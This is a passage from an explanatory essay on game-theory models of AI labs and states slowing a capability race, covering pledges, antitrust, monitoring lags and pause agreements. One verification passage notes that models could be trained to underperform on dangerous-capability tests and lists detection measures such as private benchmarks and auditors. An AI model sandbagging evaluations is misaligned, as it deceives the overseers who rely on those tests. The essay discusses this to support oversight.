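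Adding the two labs' delays together, as the illustration does, may also be wrong. The fastest lab sets the frontier, so A's delay may bring little safety if B ignores it. Suppose only the shorter of the two delays counts, and each week of it is worth 1.2 to each lab. If both labs delay for 12 weeks, each still gains 2.4, but a lab that refuses to delay while the other waits now gets nothing instead of 7.2, unless it also gains ground on the other. The slowdown is then a coordination game, in which each lab is willing to wait if it trusts the other to wait. The real situation is probably between the two versions, since safety research by a slower lab can still help everyone.

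Equal delays don't please everyone, because they preserve the labs' existing order. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya complained more harshly that the plan would concentrate power with Anthropic. A lab in second place might reasonably ask for a shorter delay, as a player who values a project less will accept only a smaller share of its cost.

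*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* takes nearly the opposite view of the laggards, suggesting that Chinese labs, which are some months behind, would give up little by waiting a few more weeks and would gain proportionally more as the gap narrowed. But if everyone waits two weeks, a lab that was six months behind is still six months behind. Chinese labs catch up only if they keep training, or keep learning from American models, while American labs slow down, and in that case American labs have less reason to sign.

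### What is left when the deal ends?

Labs can reverse a slowdown more easily than countries can rebuild scrapped missiles. Lockwood and Thomas found that being able to undo some cooperation helps patient players who punish cheating. But a lab may also be able to undo some of its past restraint. If it spends a pause buying chips and preparing training data, it can make up some of the lost time afterwards.

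Suppose each lab can later recover half of its delay. The sacrifice and the benefit of each week might both fall by half. That would leave the incentives unchanged but reduce the gain from a 12-week deal from 2.4 to 1.2. But the AI Futures Project worries that an international agreement would leave a large stock of unused computing power, which could produce a very fast burst of progress if the agreement collapsed. That burst might be more dangerous than the steady progress the deal had replaced, in which case the whole delay would have negative value.

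The group's answer for an international deal includes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. It thinks this matters less within one country. Its rule on serving outside customers would also keep chips busy with paid work, although companies might still prepare data for later use. Published safety research is the most durable contribution here, because a lab that has shared a better way to monitor its models can't take the knowledge back. Even if a deal fails after a year, the research that labs published during that year would still be of some use.

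### Labs outside the deal

In most contribution games, nobody can take away what the players have built. An AI slowdown differs because an outsider can speed up while the members wait. A Chinese lab might overtake them, or a new company might hire their impatient researchers.

The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could slow down for some time without losing its lead, which it puts at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely, because Chinese labs learn a lot from American models and algorithms and would have less to copy. Better security would also limit what they could copy. If China came close to taking the lead, American companies could speed up again. These figures are the group's judgements, and an error of a few months would change the argument considerably.

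Limited time could also create a known last round, which would make the deal unravel. An uncertain end date avoids this. If the labs care about the next release as much as this one, but each release cycle has a 10 percent chance that an outsider will force them to abandon the deal, δ is 0.9 and the recurring gap continues. If the chance rises above one in three, δ falls below 2/3 and neither lab has a reason to wait.

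Including the outsiders would be better. Amodei's plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in this order: placing outside evaluators in each company, coordinating within democratic countries, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The AI Futures Project also favours moving from domestic to international pacing as early as possible, because an international deal could provide years or even decades of extra time.

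### How much delay is enough, and who can check?

Players in the standard game know X* and can see exactly how close they are. Nobody knows how much delay would make advanced AI safe, or whether delay alone could do it, so a lab that wants to resume can always argue that the safety work is done.

An unknown threshold weakens the incentive to delay less than one might expect. Suppose each week of delay has a 5 percent chance of completing a verification regime worth 4 to each lab. That adds 0.2 to the week's expected benefit, so the delaying lab's net loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The labs also can't identify the last contribution in advance, so unraveling has no obvious starting point. But without a clear target, they have no easy way to agree on when to stop.

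The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would set a maximum. In the group's example, racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the regime reduces this to around 40 percent, or about 1 percent per company per month. The group calls this limit enormously high. It also concedes that companies would pressure the assessors and that a badly run version could be worse than a cruder rule.

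Checking progress is harder still. Measurements of a lab's capability are very noisy, and such noise undermined gradual cooperation in both Guéron's model and Lee and colleagues' experiment. Companies could tune their models to a particular benchmark, or train them to underperform on tests of dangerous skills. The AI Futures Project suggests private benchmarks, retraining models on the relevant tasks to reveal hidden ability, and auditors with extensive internal access. It would also make companies publish whatever they do with their safety allocation, which avoids having to separate safety research from capability research. A company that used this allocation to make its models more capable would be using its own resources to help its competitors.

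The group would start that allocation at about 5 percent of computing power and raise it to perhaps 25 percent once the rules worked. The first step is small because the regulator is testing its own rule, which is a different reason from Schelling's. The regulator would need to run that test even if every company were honest.

Some monitoring has begun. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access without waiting for its rivals, and called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. On the same day, Altman announced that OpenAI would also give evaluators access. These announcements are the closest thing so far to Schelling's exchange of small steps. But giving evaluators access hardly slows a lab down, so the exchange is weak evidence of whether either company would give up twelve weeks for the other.

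By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves, and described his company's voluntary first steps in the same direction. He also wrote that an accord between the White House and AI companies had advocated measures similar to embedded evaluators. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms less favorably: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits would help labs see one another's contributions, but some lab would still have to make them.

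### May rivals agree to slow down?

The players in Marx and Matthews's game may settle on any schedule, but AI companies are competitors, and competition law restricts what they can agree to.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of those subscriptions. Much of their evidence is public. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they cite Amodei's essay of 12 September and the replies that leaders of the other three companies posted the same day. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they also cite the July statement. They object to companies that "substitute collective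 restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that decides on its own to slow down.

That distinction is a problem in a contribution game because free riding makes contributions too small when each player chooses alone, without regard to the others. Labs could try to match one another's steps without any agreement, since each can see the others' releases. But they would have to guess what schedule the others had in mind, and even announcing a matching step might be risky if a court accepted the plaintiffs' view of the September posts.

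The release-gap proposal looks especially exposed to antitrust challenge, because it is a timetable for rivals' product launches. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that visible safety work during each gap might keep the proposal from looking like a cartel. That might help in public debate, but it is a weak defence in court.

Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption before starting work. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages safety cooperation and that policymakers could offer clearer protection. A law requiring every company to slow down would solve more of the problem, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves and a lab that cheated would face a penalty.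 President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and Fortune reports that he described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

### A pledge by researchers

Companies have already made something like conditional pledges. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Two labs could both make this promise and keep it without slowing down, since each is waiting for the other. The pledges in Admati and Perry's subscription game avoid this problem because they all fall due together. The labs would need someone to declare that the condition had been met, and embedded evaluators might do this.

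A separate proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, relies on individual researchers instead of companies. They would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab signed the same promise. They could take leave or work only on safety. A website would verify where signers work and keep their names secret until the pledge took effect, while publishing a running count for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". The initial list has seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. N and K are still open, and the author wants to survey researchers before setting them.

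The pledge reduces the risk of acting alone more than the release gap does. In the two-lab illustration, A loses 0.8 if it delays for two weeks and B doesn't, but a researcher who signs the pledge alone never has to stop work. The running count also lets people see support grow, which might prevent the stalemate in Battaglini and Palfrey's model, where nobody wants to be the first to make a costly commitment. Each lab must supply its own N signers, so no lab loses its researchers while a rival keeps all of its own.

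That last feature makes the pledge hard to trigger. If each of the seven labs had a 90 percent chance of reaching N, and these chances were independent, there would be only a 48 percent chance that all seven reached it. Leaving out the two Chinese labs would raise this to 59 percent, but those labs could then carry on. One commenter on the proposal estimated that labs they considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need those labs' researchers too.

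Signing also carries a risk, because the author doubts that anyone can verify a work email address without some chance of exposure. An employer who found out might punish the signer long before the pledge took effect. Like the walk to the town hall in Tabarrok's example, this could deter people from signing, but the stakes are much higher. Tabarrok would pay people for signing a pledge that failed, but a small payment won't persuade somebody who fears for their career. A low number of signatures would therefore be hard to interpret. The author suggests it could show a reluctance to act, which would strengthen the case for government regulation, but it could equally reflect fear of being identified or researchers' belief that the risk from AI isn't serious.

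If the pledge did take effect, its signers would face the problem that the release gap handles better. They would have promised to stop work for several months, perhaps without pay, and nobody would hold their contributions in escrow. Those who walked out against orders could lose their jobs, and foreign researchers on some American visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Each signer would be tempted to go back early, especially after seeing others do so. A short first stoppage, of a day or a week, would let signers find out who keeps their word before they risk more. But it would also reveal their names to their employers, so it could do them more harm than any later part of the plan.

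The researchers' leverage may be shrinking as well. Axios reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's models were writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. The pledge's author believes a walkout would still slow the labs down, but agrees that researchers may be running out of time to have a major effect this way.

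## What do formal models of AI racing say about restraint?

The two-lab illustration assumed that every week of delay brought the same benefit and that no lab could win a lasting lead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without either assumption, in which leads last and the danger depends on how far AI is ahead of safety research.

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it never falls. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The chance of disaster per unit of time depends on how far the leader is above the threshold, so a pause doesn't remove the danger until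 safety research raises the threshold to the leader's level. Pacing here means that both firms stay at the threshold by developing at speed g.

A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns e^(αA − βB) per unit of time, where α is larger than β. Its own full-speed progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's lowers it at rate β. Both firms discount the future at rate r, which is higher for more impatient firms. They care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Restraint would be easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

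### How dangerous must the race be?

The hazard can rise as the race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make an endless race, starting from the threshold, worth exactly as much to a firm as the real race with its changing danger. If the firms respond only to the current capabilities and threshold (Markov strategies), there are three regions:

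- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and tied firms on the threshold cannot sustain pacing.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

The two cutoffs come from comparing growth rates. If both firms speed up from g to 1, each firm's own progress adds (1 − g)α to its profit growth, and its rival's progress subtracts (1 − g)β. Racing together is therefore worth the risk only if the hazard is smaller than (1 − g)(α − β). A leader that slows down alone gives up the full (1 − g)α because its rival keeps racing, so it will do this only if the hazard is larger than (1 − g)α. Between the cutoffs, each firm would slow down if it expected the other to do the same.

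### Why does slowing down alone fail?

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With r = 3 and an effective hazard of 0.9, the leading firm's prospects per unit of its current profit are as follows.

| What the firms do | Profit growth | Growth minus hazard | Value if it lasted forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.1 | 0.345 |
| Leader paces, follower races | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |

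The value in each row is 1 / (3 − growth minus hazard). In the last row, the leader's progress adds 1 to its profit growth and the follower's progress subtracts 1. This can't last forever, because the follower eventually catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where the leader starts on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The value of the slowdown depends on what happens after that.

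- If the rival then paces too, the leader gets 0.3699.
- If the rival keeps racing and the leader resumes, it gets 0.3396.
- If the leader races from the start, it gets 0.3448.

If its rival always races, a leader that slows down gains only a short period of safety and loses its lead, so slowing down isn't worthwhile. Both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. The rival must also be willing to stop racing once it has caught up.

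Firms that expect each other to pace will do so only from some starting points. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 anywhere above the threshold. A leader on the threshold will wait for its rival only if its lead is smaller than about 0.29. With a larger lead, the wait is too long and the leader prefers to race forever. Tied firms race forever if they are more than about 0.06 above the threshold, because during a pause they would give up growth and still face the hazard until safety caught up. Firms that would have paced if they had started early enough may therefore refuse to do so later.

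Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less speed. At g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.9 rules out universal racing. At g = 0.2, the cutoffs rise to 0.8 and 1.6. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can, because the racers then pull away from the threshold so slowly that little danger builds up.

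### Would two states pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a much simpler model with the same three regions. Two states each choose once, simultaneously, whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses C. The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers.

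For equally capable states, a winner that takes everything (W = 1) and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results.

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race, or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

At C = 8.9, a catastrophe is almost nine times as bad as a safe win is good. If W is 0.7 instead, the cutoffs fall to 0.8 and 5.9. With W = 1 and twice as much uncertainty about the technology, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting does less to secure a win.

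Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. They argue that governments increasingly see the cost of losing control, C, as high, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows that people are worried, but not whether a government would put C at 1 or at 10, and whether a moratorium serves its interest depends on that value. The pause in their model is also milder than a ban. Two states that both pause still compete to develop superintelligence, but do so safely, so the result supports pacing more directly than it supports a moratorium.

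The two models differ on how leaders behave. Suppose one state would win 95 percent of the time if both made the same choice. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, that state always pauses, while the laggard races unless C is above 3.9. In the earlier example, however, a firm with a large lead preferred to race forever. This is because a state that wants a single prize at the end can go slowly if it will probably win anyway, whereas a firm that earns more with every improvement loses money as soon as it slows down. AI companies and governments may therefore respond to a large lead in opposite ways.

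### What can threats add?

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms condition their speed on the full history of the race, so firms can use grim punishment, racing forever after anyone leaves the agreed path. They proved that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, two firms tied on the threshold can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each prefers mutual pacing to mutual racing. With the profits used above, this gives the same lower cutoff, so threats don't make permanent pacing possible at any lower level of danger.

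No rival can go faster than a firm at full speed, so a firm that starts level and races gets at least the value of mutual racing, whatever its rival does. If pacing is worth less to the firm than that, no threat will stop it from racing.

The result also covers profits whose growth may change as the technology improves. In that case, the firms can sustain permanent pacing only if it is better for them than racing at every capability level they will reach. If both know that racing will become more attractive than pacing at some later level, they can't sustain it today. Cooperation unravels similarly in a contribution game with a known last round.

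Threats can also support cooperation that is bad for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the hazard lies between the cutoffs and the firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which each firm gets a turn at risky development, and both firms prefer it to pacing. This requires r plus the hazard to be below α, which is impossible in the example, where r is 3. When risk is low and the firms are impatient enough, tied firms on the threshold race in every equilibrium. For α = 2 and β = 1, they are impatient enough when r plus the effective hazard exceeds 5.

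### How long can a firm hide its progress?

All this assumes that each firm immediately sees the other speed up. In practice, companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a deployment lag, L, between when a firm makes progress and when that progress brings profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival.

Suppose again that the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold. If one firm could race while the other went on pacing forever, its profit would grow at 1.5, or 0.6 after subtracting the hazard, which is worth 1 / 2.4 = 0.417. That is more than the 0.4 from mutual pacing. If the rival responded at once, cheating would be worth only 0.345. With a lag, the value of cheating lies in between:

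0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L).

This reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.61, so players can sustain pacing with any lag up to that length. After a lag that long, the cheat leads by 0.30 and keeps that lead even after the rival starts racing. The next table gives the results for other constant hazards.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
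| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any length |

Once the hazard reaches 1, a firm doesn't want to race alone even if nobody ever finds out. These times don't convert naturally into months, because the example's growth and discount rates are only illustrative. Both firms racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, because if one of two tied firms slows down alone, the other still advances the frontier.

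An independent evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag and so make pacing possible at lower levels of danger. But the assumption that hidden models are harmless is doubtful after OpenAI's July breach, which involved an unreleased model. If hidden models are dangerous too, a company that cheats takes on the risk before it earns any extra profit, which makes cheating less tempting but more harmful.

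In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much monitoring two countries would pay for. The countries agree to pause AI development while continuing safety research, and one starts six months behind the other. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time and 1.0 if it does. A country no longer gains by cheating once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

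The leader needs to detect cheating before the follower overtakes its frozen technology. A follower that began cheating at the start of the pause would need 12 months to overtake the leader. Because both countries keep adding computing power, the same secret project would take only 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. Inspectors therefore have to work harder as the pause goes on to keep the chance of detecting the project in time at 32 percent.

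Neither country will pay more for inspections than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, this means the response time can't fall below 6.9 months. It reaches that minimum after 18.9 months of pausing, so the pause can't last longer than that. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start. If both countries commit to the same safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable, the limit is 25.5 months. The AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement includes a five-year pause, which is longer than any of these limits.

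The exact dates deserve little weight because Gan chose the national payoffs for illustration. A 32 percent chance of detection deters a country only if it weighs the odds as the model assumes, and a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. In this calibration, even if the follower cheats, a leader that waits out a planned 36-month pause and then restarts still reaches the final milestone first. The shrinking response time is therefore a problem mainly if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example in a military crisis. The response time shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so an agreement that also froze computing power would keep it from shrinking.

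### What changes if stopping is permanent?

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause if all their competitors paused too. Anthropic's Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote these remarks and ask why this is so hard. In their July 2026 model, each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it has already built. The danger comes from building new technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

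If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far the race goes. Going further raises a firm's profit at some rate but puts all its future profits at risk. Once the hazard rate exceeds the rate of profit growth, a firm will stop if its rival has. Either firm can then end the race by stopping first, because the other will see this and stop too.

Suppose profits have the same form as before, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and the hazard starts low and rises. In every equilibrium, the firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.5. If they could commit to a common stopping point, they would choose 0.25, where the hazard equals their joint profit growth of α − β. Competing firms therefore still stop, but at twice the hazard they would choose together.

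With other kinds of profit, firms can stop at different points in different equilibria, but no earlier than a firm with no active rival would and no later than the ceiling. In one example, where technology lowers the firms' production costs, these limits are 0.511 and 0.588 units of time into the race.

The ceiling can disappear if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Suppose now that the hazard is a constant 1, r is 0.1, and a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone is worth 0.74 if the rival never finds out. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the delay averages more than 15 units of time, but with a shorter average delay the firms stop in every equilibrium. Even then, each firm would like the other to stop first, so they may race past the ceiling for a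 while, though for less time when they can detect a stop sooner.

The tolerable delay of 15 is long compared with the average time to disaster, which is one unit. With that delay, the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of hearing the news before a disaster. A firm will take even this small chance of ending the race because the race is so deadly, so the result doesn't show that lax monitoring is good enough for a less dangerous technology.

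Fudenberg and Koh then make each firm unsure whether its rival is rational or a type that never stops. The next table uses their formulas with an average detection delay of 2.

| Chance that a rival is rational | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Never stop |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Both stop at once, or neither ever stops |
| Above 17.4% | Can stop at once; endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows |

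At a 50 percent chance, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4 percent in any equilibrium, so even modest trust makes an endless race unlikely in this example.

Faster detection can prevent firms from stopping. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that its rival is rational. The firms can stop together if the average detection delay is above 2.3. With a shorter delay, they can't, because each is tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first and letting the rival follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. At delays in between, neither firm stops in any equilibrium. With these numbers, the problem arises only if the chance of a rational rival is between about 7 and 12 percent, so it is a weak argument against better monitoring.

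Making stops permanent helps because a firm that sees its rival stop knows it will not start again. But it leaves the firm that stopped unable to respond if the rival races on. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if firms could resume, the ceiling would no longer hold. Threats to resume could sustain a longer race or persuade both firms to stop well before the ceiling. The September model, which allows reversible pauses, has both kinds of outcome. This is in line with Lockwood and Thomas's finding that the ability to withdraw cooperation makes punishment stronger.

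The two papers also treat danger differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reversibility. In July's model, two firms that stop are safe immediately, while in September's they must wait for safety research to catch up. The July paper also considers a permanent risk that depends on the most advanced technology ever built. In that case, firms are restrained by how fast the risk is growing, and a high but steady risk doesn't stop them. Raising the risk by the same amount at every level of technology prolongs the race, because firms that may not survive anyway have less to protect.

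### Do any of these models have small steps?

The 2026 models do not include stepwise commitments. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm makes one permanent decision to stop. Roussel and colleagues give each state a single choice, and Gan analyses the decision to comply or cheat at one review date. Firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can adjust their speed by any amount, but tied firms on the threshold go straight to speed g. As with the recurring release gap, they don't need to slow down in steps, because either firm can quickly return to full speed.

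Whether a gradual slowdown would help in that model depends on how the hazard changes with distance above the threshold. Suppose both firms start on the threshold and slow only halfway, from 1 to 0.75. The next table uses the same example, first with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, and then with a hazard that rises from zero in proportion to the distance and has the same effective value.

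| Joint speed | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| 0.75 | 0.317 | 0.363 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

With a constant hazard, the half-measure is worse than racing because the firms still pass the threshold and face the full danger, but grow more slowly. Nearly all the benefit of restraint comes at the last step, as it does in a contribution game with a large completion jump. With a rising hazard, each reduction in speed brings some of the benefit, so a schedule of gradually tighter limits suits this kind of hazard much better.

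An older model, in the preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), does have instalments. Two states accumulate knowledge about AI, and at some unknown point one more discovery will produce a transformative AI that gives its owner a lasting advantage. Research also sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one unit of older knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to share or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends for good.

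This resembles Schelling's exchange of small contributions. The leader makes small transfers that it can't take back, and the laggard must keep its side of the deal to receive the next one. Nobody knows which discovery will be the last, so the deal has no known final round from which to unravel. However, the leader keeps its final discovery to itself.

Paying the laggard money can fail where sharing knowledge works. Under a cash deal, the gap widens until the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

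For the same reason, the deal sometimes works only when the laggard is a certain distance behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, that distance is exactly two discoveries. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries. Lower stakes don't necessarily make the deal easier to reach. When losing the race is a quarter as bad, the laggard accepts the deal at any distance, but the leader no longer thinks it worth offering.

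Stafford and Trager also found versions of the deal that work when one side can't observe whether the other is complying. If the laggard can do research in secret, the deal can still hold as long as transformative AI is many discoveries away or accidents are likely or severe enough. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can promise to share one unit of knowledge at fixed intervals instead. That version is fragile because a leader that has made no discoveries for a while may have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

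Their historical comparison is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Only nine states now have them, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But some studies the draft cites found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, so the knowledge a leader hands over may bring the laggard closer to the technology it has promised not to build.

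The deal also restrains only the laggard. It prevents the accidents that the laggard's research would have caused, but the leader continues towards transformative AI at the same speed.
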